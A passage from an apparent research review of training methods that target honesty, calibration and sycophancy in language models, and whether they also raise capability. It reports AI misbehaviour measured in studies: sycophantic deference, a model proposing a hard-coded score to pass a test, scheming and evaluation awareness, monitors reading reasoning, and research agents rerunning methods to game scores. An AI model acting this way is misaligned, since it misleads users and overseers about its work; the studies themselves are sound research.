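Suppose the shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The weighted total is −0.81, so with a constant of 1 the advantage rises by 0.81. If the model could give the correct answer at every point, or at none, the total is zero and the response gets no bonus.

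During training, the method compares the quick answers with the correct answer and rewards reasoning that makes a correct answer more likely. Despite the method's name, the model never has to state how confident it is. Rewarding such reasoning is reasonable, but it is close to rewarding capability directly. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the method also gives partial credit to failed attempts that were on the right track.

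Gai and colleagues compared it mainly with GRPO without the added term.

| Model and test | Ordinary GRPO | Progressive confidence shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard Countdown | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy Countdown | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SciQA | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SciQA | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQA | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard competition problems | 32.2% | 35.1% |
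| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025, at least one success in 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and SciQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy on hard Countdown rose by 42 points. To find out how much of this gain came from partial credit, the researchers applied the new term only to correct responses. Accuracy still rose by 24 points, so discouraging early commitment seems to help substantially on this task.

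The other gains are smaller. The AIME competition has 30 problems, so the rise from 36.7% to 43.3% means two more problems solved. On SciQA, a rival method called SELF scored 62.1% with the smallest model, lower than ordinary GRPO, so outperforming SELF is weak evidence for the new method. The new method also samples 60 extra answers for every response, and the comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't separate the benefit of the idea from that of the extra computation and marking.

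In one experiment relevant to honesty, the researchers gave the two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mathematics problems with a misleading hint inserted, and a program checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share that did so rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a harder version of GSM8K. In this rare case, the same training raised both a capability score and a measure of openness, although no part of the reward concerned hints.

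The result is still modest, because after training the model mentioned the hint in fewer than a quarter of its AIME responses and fewer than a tenth of the others. The measure also doesn't show whether the model followed the hint, and a model that mentions a misleading hint and then follows it is more transparent but no more accurate. The tests covered only mathematics, the subject of the training, so they don't show whether the openness extends to other subjects.

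### Learning from an ideal Bayesian reasoner

Calibrated confidence applies to one answer at one moment. When evidence arrives gradually, a model also has to change its confidence by the right amount. By Bayes' rule, the correct new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied belief updating with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there are 624 possible sets of preferences. An ideal reasoner starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. If the user picks an expensive direct flight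 over a cheap one with two stops, the reasoner rules out the preferences that would have led to the cheap flight and shares their probability among the rest.

After five rounds, this ideal reasoner predicted the user's choice on new sets of flights 81% of the time. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was right 37% of the time, which was barely above chance and had not improved since the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that without special training, language models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

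The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on two kinds of conversation. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight the ideal reasoner would have guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The users, the format and the amount of data were the same in both.

| Gemma 2 9B, accuracy after the last round | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
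|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (the training task) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training on guesses, including wrong ones, worked better than training on correct answers. This also held for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on all three tasks, with results averaged over three training runs.

A likely reason is that the ideal reasoner knows no more than the model does. In the first round nobody could know what the user wants, so training on the correct recommendation can only teach the model to guess, not to use evidence. Askell and colleagues had warned that copying an expert's humility fails when the expert knows different things from the model. The ideal reasoner avoids that problem because its uncertainty is exactly what the model's should be.

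The skill transferred to flights with up to eight features and to real product descriptions, for which the researchers could not easily build an ideal reasoner. When 500 people acted as users, the models trained on guesses again beat those trained on correct answers. They beat the untrained models in only some model families, because people have predictable tastes and the untrained models' first guesses were already good.

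All of these tests, however, involved inferring someone's preferences from their choices. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can learn general reasoning skills from examples, but they didn't test medical diagnosis, mathematics or calibration on factual questions. It is also unclear whether the result counts as alignment or capability. Working out what a user wants is part of both, so a single improvement in these scores could easily be counted twice.

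### What the training puts into the model

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the same models had learned to reason about probabilities or only to imitate the results. The Gemma model trained on guesses chose the same flight as the ideal reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. When the first model disagreed with the ideal reasoner, it usually picked the reasoner's second choice.

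The researchers next trained linear probes to recover the ideal reasoner's beliefs from each model's internal representations. The probes worked on both fine-tuned models but were more accurate on the one trained on guesses. Because a model can represent a belief without using it, the researchers then replaced the representation with one typical of a user who, for example, strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on guesses behaved correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52%, which is close to chance, for the model trained on correct answers.

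Tsvilodub and colleagues also put the beliefs they had read from each model into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal reasoner by only 2 points, to 86%, for the model trained on guesses, and by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on correct answers. The second model's recommendations therefore didn't make full use of the information it had about the user. Training on guesses gave a model better beliefs and also taught it to use them in its recommendations.

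The beliefs were still imperfect, and the researchers had to change many parts of the network at once to affect the recommendation. They conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They studied only the flight task, so the internal evidence can't establish whether the model uses the same mechanisms when it judges a scientific claim or a user's argument.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) extends the approach to models that choose their own questions. The teacher picks the question expected to be most informative, and the student learns to write out its beliefs as it goes. When recommending a film, for example, the student lists how much it estimates the user would enjoy each candidate, then recommends the top one. A person can then check whether the recommendation follows from those estimates. The tasks, which also include decoding circuits and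 guessing words, are more varied than booking flights, but each still has a teacher that can calculate or approximate the right beliefs.

### Sycophancy as a mistake in updating

A model that becomes more confident when a user says "I think this is true" may be sycophantic, or it may be updating reasonably, since the user may know something. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *BASIL*. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome given the evidence, then ask again after adding that a named third person believes it will happen, and once more after adding that the user believes it. The third person's opinion should be about as informative as the user's, so any extra movement towards the user's view looks like sycophancy.

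They measure movement in log odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so that a change of one percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. If a model's estimate is 60% at first, 70% after the third person's opinion and 80% after the user's, the total shift is 0.98. Of that, 0.44 is a response to anyone's opinion and 0.54 is a response to the user in particular.

They also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The model states how likely the outcome is before seeing the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule uses these to give the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence, and the Bayesian error is the gap between that and the probability it does state. The measure doesn't need an agreed answer, so it works for moral questions and for predicting how a conversation will end.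 But a model could score well with foolish beliefs, as long as they were consistent.

Atwell and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning on 600 cases in which the model's own estimates had been most consistent, and direct preference optimisation to make the more consistent of two estimates more likely. Both methods reduced Bayesian error, but their effect on sycophancy depended on how the researchers asked for the probabilities.

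| Llama 3.2 1B | Total shift | Response to a third person | Extra response to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once: untrained | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Asked once: supervised | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Asked once: preference training | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Asked five times: untrained | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Asked five times: supervised | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Asked five times: preference training | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

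Preference training reduced the total shift under both methods. When the researchers asked once, supervised training nearly eliminated the special deference to the user but made the model much more responsive to a third person. When they asked repeatedly, the total shift increased after supervised training. The model may have become less inclined to flatter but more easily swayed by anyone's opinion, which would hardly be better judgement.

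BASIL's measurements allow that an opinion can be evidence, but it trains models to give the same probability whether or not anyone has given an opinion. A model that learned this perfectly would ignore a doctor's view of a patient as completely as a stranger's. Weighing testimony is a different skill from resisting pressure, and teaching it would require a training set with both reliable and unreliable speakers.

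Atwell and colleagues tested the trained models for sycophancy and consistency on the same three kinds of task that supplied the training data. The results are some evidence that rewarding coherent beliefs can reduce sycophancy in a very small model, but they do not show whether that model also became better at reasoning about anything else.

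## Training broad honesty traits with reinforcement learning

Most of the training methods described so far teach one skill to a small open model. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to strengthen fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness and openness about uncertainty. The training raised scores on tests of both alignment and capability compared with a compute-matched baseline. The alignment gains mostly held up when the researchers tested several other explanations for them, but the researchers didn't run the same checks on the capability gains.

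### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

| Trait | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claims as much as the evidence supports and no more |
| Metacognitive transparency | Shows its assumptions, doubts and corrections so that a person can check them |
| Corrigibility | Accepts correction or shutdown without manipulating anyone |
| Downside-aware planning | Spots serious risks early and prefers steps that people can undo |
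| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protects the weaker party's safety and freedom to choose |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Prefers open criteria to prestige or dominance |
| Universalizable fairness | Applies standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places |
| Human-protective helpfulness | Solves the task without harming or degrading people |
| Option-preserving patience | Considers delayed effects and keeps future choices open |
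| Constraint-honest pragmatism | Pursues the real goal without quietly breaking the rules |
| Situational attunement | Fits the help to the user's actual state and limits |
| De-escalatory firmness | Stays calm in a conflict without giving in |
| Dense usefulness | Fits a lot of practical help into a short reply |
| Bounded initiative | Moves an unclear task forward in steps that others can review |
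| Controlled exploration | Considers several different options, then settles on one |

Truthfulness and metacognitive transparency are clearly epistemic traits. Others, such as downside-aware planning, depend partly on weighing uncertain evidence, while traits like staying calm in a conflict have little to do with evidence. The model trained on all fifteen traits together, so the study can't show how much the epistemic ones contributed.

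To make the training data, the researchers gave a language model a description of one trait and one domain at a time and had it write a realistic conversation. They steered it towards hard cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough. The twelve domains include health, law, education, business and creative writing.

Each conversation comes with its own criteria for a good reply. In one conversation about truthfulness, a user drafting a blog post on turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a 2020 clinical trial that the assistant had earlier cited as showing large benefits. The model should clearly retract the claim, invent no new citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from the stronger evidence on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims that the user can check.

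These criteria reward subject knowledge as well as honesty. A model that knows nothing about research on ulcerative colitis could honestly retract the claim and still fail to separate the two bodies of evidence. The domains also include mathematics, scientific research and engineering, which are close to the subjects of the capability tests the researchers later ran.

### Replacing 5% of the training data

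Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model. They trained the baseline only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other copy, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations and kept the total computation the same. On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. The trait-trained model scored higher on truthfulness (0.542 versus 0.371) and metacognitive transparency (0.467 versus 0.323).

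More importantly, scores improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests that others had built separately. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by luck, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. After this correction, 30 tests showed a significant improvement and three, which the paper doesn't name, showed a significant decline.

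Two further runs tested whether the gains required training on the tested subjects. In the first, the researchers left health and science out of the trait conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental health tests by similar amounts. In the second, the 5% was all health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points.

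| Test outside health (higher is better) | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference is small enough to be chance, but the others are significant. The gain in coding is striking because the medical conversations contain no examples of what to do when a program can't pass its tests without cheating. One explanation is that the training strengthens a general persona that behaves better in many settings.

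The trait-trained model also resisted some attempts to make it behave badly. When a prompt told the models to give misleading medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't just become worse at following prompts. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but the researchers acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

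### The same conversations with a different reward

Unlike the baseline, the trait-trained model was trained on new conversations and with a new kind of reward. To separate the effects of these two changes, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions.

This control model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative tests of alignment, health and mental health, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Practice on difficult conversations was therefore not enough to produce the alignment gains, and the reward must have mattered. Few of the epistemic training studies have such a good control.

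The control doesn't fully establish that rewarding good traits was what mattered. The trait reward used criteria written for each conversation, such as what a good reply about Crohn's disease should contain. If the helpfulness reward used one general standard for every conversation, as the word "generic" suggests, it gave the model much less precise feedback. A stricter control would reward helpfulness using equally detailed criteria for each conversation. The ten tests also leave out coding, where the health-only model made its largest published gain.

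### More refusals and tests the model might recognise

A model can look safer by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals remained rare but nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%. The paper doesn't show how many of these refusals were justified.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, and its average gain across all 20 was 11.0 points. The average gain was 19.9 points on the seven tests that used trait conversations like those in training, but 6.1 points on the other 13. On a test of scheming, refusals rose from 27.3% to 37.4% and the gain among answered questions was only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement on that test probably came from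 refusing.

Even this comparison may slightly favour the trait-trained model. If it tends to refuse when it would otherwise have answered badly, its remaining answers are its better ones, while the baseline's answers to the same questions include both good and bad. Still, refusals can't explain results like the one on impossible coding tasks, where the trait-trained model refused less often than the baseline and scored 21.8 points higher on answered questions.

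A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, so the researchers looked separately at the 16 of the 53 tests that use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16, so the gains don't depend on artificial prompts. But its average gain on these 16 tests was smaller, at 3.6 points. The average across all 53 was 9.1, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as much.

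That gap might mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or it might just mean that the artificial tests provoke more bad behaviour and so leave more room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out evaluation awareness. They didn't report whether the trait-trained model mentioned being tested more often in its reasoning, which would have been a useful check.

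The researchers checked whether the model had become better at hiding bad behaviour. They had another language model read its written reasoning and try to detect misbehaviour. They scored this monitor by multiplying the share of bad responses it caught by the share of good responses it cleared. The score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test, and slightly on tests of deceptive tool use and impossible coding tasks. These results make it less likely that the model had learned to hide bad behaviour, although a monitor can't detect a motive that never appears in the reasoning.

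In the same analysis, the two models misbehaved about equally often on impossible coding tasks, each in a little under half of cases. The reduction in cheating may therefore depend on which version of the test researchers use or how they score it.

### The capability scores

| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
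| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant. The mathematics gain is about as large as the science gain, but its interval includes zero. The difference in following instructions could easily be due to chance.

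Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of lost capability, and the scores support that well for these four skills. The result is useful because the trait-trained model had 5% less standard training data than the baseline. Song and colleagues usually saw a small drop in accuracy on sound problems when they replaced 10% of a model's mathematics problems with unanswerable ones, but Jagadeesh and colleagues saw no similar drop.

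The scores in the table have several possible explanations, so they don't show that learning to be honest made the model better at science and programming.

The simplest explanation is that the trait conversations taught some of the tested material. These conversations include scientific reasoning, mathematical proofs and debugging, and the criteria reward getting the details right. A model might learn better habits for science questions from them even if nobody rewarded its honesty.

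The model trained on trait conversations may also have scored higher because standard training slightly damaged the baseline's scientific ability and the trait conversations prevented some of that damage. The table doesn't show whether this happened, because it gives scores only at the end of training. Lee and Lee found something like this with their calibration rewards, which mostly preserved accuracy on other subjects instead of raising it above the starting level.

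The training could have improved software engineering scores by making the model cheat less, without teaching it anything new about programming. In a published example, a user wants to improve a program that identifies abusive comments, and a test requires it to reach a high score. The baseline model suggests making the program return a fixed score so that the test passes, while the trait-trained model suggests training a real classifier. On a coding benchmark with hidden tests, the first approach would fail and the second might pass.

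That would be a shared cause, since the same change would make the model more honest and more useful. It would also be elicitation, because the model could already write the real solution. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for higher scores on multiple-choice science questions.

Finally, the result might be partly luck. The study's error bars cover variation between samples, and the researchers don't report how many times they trained each version, in either the main text or the appendices. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 4.7 points about one time in ten, and by at least 7.1 points about one time in 80. The actual variation at OpenAI could be smaller or larger.

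### What a capability claim would need

The paper's most important omission, in both the main text and the appendices, is the capability scores of the model trained on the same conversations for generic helpfulness. If that model also scored about 76% on GPQA Diamond, the conversations probably caused the gain and the trait reward added little, but if it scored about 71%, like the baseline, the trait reward is the more likely cause.

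The experiment currently has three of the design's four groups for alignment but only two for capability. It therefore can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the reward, and the cause of the capability gain is unknown.

Capability scores for the health-only model would also help. That model was trained on no trait conversations about programming or mathematics, so a 7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro would be hard to attribute to extra practice. The model trained without health and science conversations could provide a similar test for GPQA Diamond. The researchers had already trained all these models, so measuring their capability would have taken far fewer resources than the original experiment.

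Even with those scores, a strong claim would need several training runs per group, along with the starting model's scores and the length of each model's reasoning. Even if the groups used equal computation in training, a model that has learned to check its assumptions might use more on a test by producing longer reasoning. Users might still welcome the higher scores, but those scores would require more computation on each question.

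Someone would also have to train a model on truthfulness and metacognitive transparency, without the other thirteen traits, to attribute the capability gain to epistemic training in particular. The gain in the present study might instead come from a trait such as "dense usefulness", which rewards a model for fitting more practical help into each reply.

### Alignment tests that also measure knowledge

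Conversely, some of the alignment gains may really be capability gains. HealthBench, for example, scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, which reward correct facts as well as responsible advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the health gains were especially large on measures of factual accuracy, error avoidance and clinically appropriate guidance. Factual accuracy is close to what GPQA Diamond measures in other sciences.

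This doesn't undermine the overall alignment result. The trait-trained model improved on nine of ten internal health and mental health tests. If all ten belong to the set of 53, removing them leaves 35 improvements on 43 tests, nearly the same proportion. But treating a higher HealthBench score as evidence of alignment and a higher GPQA score as evidence of capability may count some of the same improvement twice.

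In another part of the study, the researchers examined this overlap by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The average rank correlation between the tests was only 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and coding. Capability therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the original correlation. Both before and after the adjustment, a single combination of scores captured about 28% of the variation between models, compared with 15–21% in randomly shuffled data.

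These are modest signs of a common alignment factor, and they come from 13 related models by one developer. By comparison, *Safetywashing* found that a single factor explained about 71% of the variation in capability scores among chat models. The abilities and habits that make up alignment seem much less closely related than those that make up capability, which makes the broad gains from health conversations more surprising.

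### An open replication

OpenAI hasn't published its training environments or data, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien reported an attempt to replicate it with open models and newly generated conversations. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt.

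People outside OpenAI had to rebuild the data themselves and reproduced the main alignment results, which is valuable confirmation. Their trained model did better on trait conversations in domains this training hadn't covered, improved on separate alignment benchmarks and became more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona.

The same approach had much weaker effects on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that newer models may already show the traits well enough to have little room for improvement, or that improving them would take better conversations than the ones they generated. Better-written conversations should restore the effect if the data was the problem, but if the models had little left to gain, trait training may become less useful as ordinary training improves. OpenAI's own trait scores rose from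 o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, which gives some support to the idea that newer models have less room to improve, though GPT-5.5 still did relatively poorly on corrigibility and metacognitive transparency.

The summary of the replication lists no capability result, so it adds support only for OpenAI's alignment findings. Samyani and Jozdien have released their code, data and trained models, so anyone could test the models on science and coding to see whether their capability also rose. The weaker results on two models are also a reason for caution about the original capability scores. If even the alignment gains depend on the model and the quality of the data, there is little reason to assume that an unexplained capability gain of 5 to 7 points would appear elsewhere.

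### When researchers discard methods that lower capability

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic's fellows programme. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. The agents trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes per method and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

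For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if just one benchmark didn't improve. They also tested the models on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). If a model did significantly worse than the original on any of these tests, they rejected the method regardless of its safety score.

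The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a safety benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that alignment training can reduce a known failure without destroying general ability. It is much weaker evidence that alignment training usually preserves ability, because the researchers had removed the methods that most clearly damaged it.

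Such a rule can make the alignment tax seem smaller than it is if researchers look only at the methods that pass. Suppose every method lowers a score by 12 points, measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the researchers reject any method that appears to lose more than 12. About half the methods would pass by luck, and those would appear to lose only about 9 points on average.

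The actual rule was about that lenient, because the researchers rejected a method only if its confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. Each IFEval score came from 200 prompts, so at 75% accuracy the interval extends about 6 points either way, and a method had to score about 12 points lower to be rejected. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points across the capability tests and say that the rule can exclude a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

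The winning methods' scores suggest that some capability was lost. MMLU stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winners, and GSM8K did so for seven, but IFEval fell for all ten. The IFEval drops were between 9.5 and 12.0 points for the winning methods against prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy problems and hallucination. Any single drop could be noise, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance, even though several problems shared the same starting model. GSM8K also fell by 10.0 points for the winning method against reward hacking.

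The agents knew about the capability check and looked for methods that would pass it. In a shared survey, one agent recommended mixing in more ordinary examples as "a cheap, literature-supported way to buy back capability margin". Developers who want safer products should do the same, but it means that the final capability scores reflect this search as well as the effects of alignment training.

Picking the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each problem exaggerates the safety gains too. Some agents exploited this by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts the researchers confirmed. The unseen benchmark and separate behavioural audits guard against this exaggeration for safety, but no comparable fresh test was run for capability.

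The human baseline also hints at an alignment tax. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero on safety. Unlike the agents, these people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the result is weak evidence about their skill. But it suggests that a reasonable first attempt at making a model safer often fails to improve every safety measure or reduces capability too much.

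In an early follow-up on a much stronger model, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected methods that significantly worsened any of the ten problems, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more aware of being tested. The best remaining method scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. Because methods that increased refusals had already been rejected, this result isn't evidence that alignment training avoids extra refusals. OpenAI's experiment had no such filter, as far as the paper describes, so the rise in everyday refusals from 1.5% to 2.7% was visible in its results.

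To learn how often alignment training reduces capability, researchers would need the scores of all 1,601 methods, including the rejected ones. They could then see whether the methods that improved safety most also tended to lose the most capability, and whether any raised both on a larger test. Chen and colleagues have run unusually many experiments for this purpose, but tests with only 200 or 300 questions are too small to detect most of the gains or losses of a few points that matter here.

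## How far the gains transfer, and what carries them

Suppose a model has learned to notice when a problem leaves out the length of James's sprints. Researchers could test it on tasks at four levels of similarity to its training.

1. **New items of the same task:** another school problem with a number missing.
2. **A new format:** the same kind of problem as a multiple-choice question or a table of figures.
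3. **A new subject:** a chemistry question that leaves out a concentration.
4. **A new skill:** solving a complete physics problem, or finding a bug in a program.

The order is rough, since a test can require a new skill in a familiar subject. For each of the main training studies, the table gives the farthest test on which results improved by more than a few questions.

| Study | What the training taught | Farthest test passed | Step | Alignment and capability both measured? |
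|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Saying "I don't know" to unanswerable mathematics | Unanswerable factual questions | Subject | Yes |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Asking for a missing number | Competition problems with a missing condition | Items | Yes |
| Qiu, Wu and colleagues | Reporting a missing premise | Common-sense questions with a missing premise | Subject | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Asking for missing details | New questions of the same kind | Items | Yes |
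| Ryu and colleagues | Reconstructing arguments | Judging legal arguments, after practice at that too | Skill | Capability only |
| Liu and colleagues | Choosing the better action | Carrying out tasks, after imitation training | Skill | Capability only |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Judging mathematical answers | Solving mathematics problems | Skill | Capability only |
| Wang, Yue and Chen | Writing critiques | Solving mathematics problems | Skill | Partly |
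| Damani and colleagues | Stating calibrated confidence | Confidence on unrelated subjects | Subject | Yes |
| Qiu, Sha and colleagues | Inferring flight preferences | Recommending hotels and products | Subject | Hard to separate |
| Atwell and colleagues | Giving consistent probabilities | New cases of the same tasks | Items | Alignment only |
| Gai and colleagues | Not settling on an answer early | Acknowledging misleading hints | Skill | Yes |
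| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Good conduct in health conversations | Not cheating on coding tasks | Skill | Only in another version of the model |

Gains in abstention and calibration transferred to new subjects, while most capability gains transferred to a new skill in a familiar subject, such as from judging mathematics to solving it. No study found gains that transferred only as far as a new format, but these studies rarely changed the format alone. The effect of format is worth testing separately. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) tested a small model on new tools with and without a new format. On simple tasks, the supervised methods that had done best in training got much worse when both the tools and the format were new, but not when only the tools were.

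### How far ordinary training transfers

Gains from epistemic training would be easier to believe if training on one subject usually helped with others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to reproduce a larger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Each score below is an average of four tests.

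| Tests | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, instructions and similar tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper gives an average of 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%. Almost all of the supervised model's gain in the middle row comes from a planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. Its average on the other three tests rose by only one point, compared with nearly ten for reinforcement learning. The planning gain is so large that it may partly reflect learning the answer format.

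Many researchers concluded from results like these that reinforcement learning generalises and supervised fine-tuning memorises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well supervised fine-tuning generalises depends heavily on how it is done. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed the same weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, its score on GPQA-Diamond had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 37.5% to 55.1%. Scores on several tests fell before they rose, so stopping early would have made the training look harmful on those tests.

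Extra updates don't fully explain the improvement. After 640 updates, a model trained on 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one trained on 20,000 examples once scored 46.8%. In another comparison with the same number of updates, supervised training scored higher than GRPO on all five reasoning tests, though the two methods used different amounts of computation.

The strength of the starting model mattered too. The same data that helped the 14-billion-parameter model across the board did little for a 1.7-billion-parameter one and sometimes made it worse. Many studies of epistemic training used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so their failure to find transfer is weak evidence about larger models.

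Other work still finds an advantage for reinforcement learning in some settings. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised training helped most on tests outside the training domain. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to copy common patterns when they faced new combinations of familiar parts.

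### Habits of reasoning

Gains might transfer between tasks through habits such as checking each step. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen was already much more likely to verify its results and to backtrack, or abandon an approach that isn't working.

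To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the examples with filler of the same length, Llama finished at 30–35%, about the same as without any examples.

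They also trained Llama on a less specialised source of the habits, 8.3 million tokens of rewritten web mathematics containing a lot of verification and backtracking. It again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. A version trained on similar material without these habits improved much less.

This is some of the best evidence that an epistemic habit can cause a capability gain, because the experiments separate the habit from both correct answers and length. But the examples with wrong answers only prepared Llama to learn from later training, which did reward correct answers. All the tests used Countdown, where a player can check any attempt by doing the arithmetic. Checking may help less with questions where a model can't easily tell whether its answer is right.

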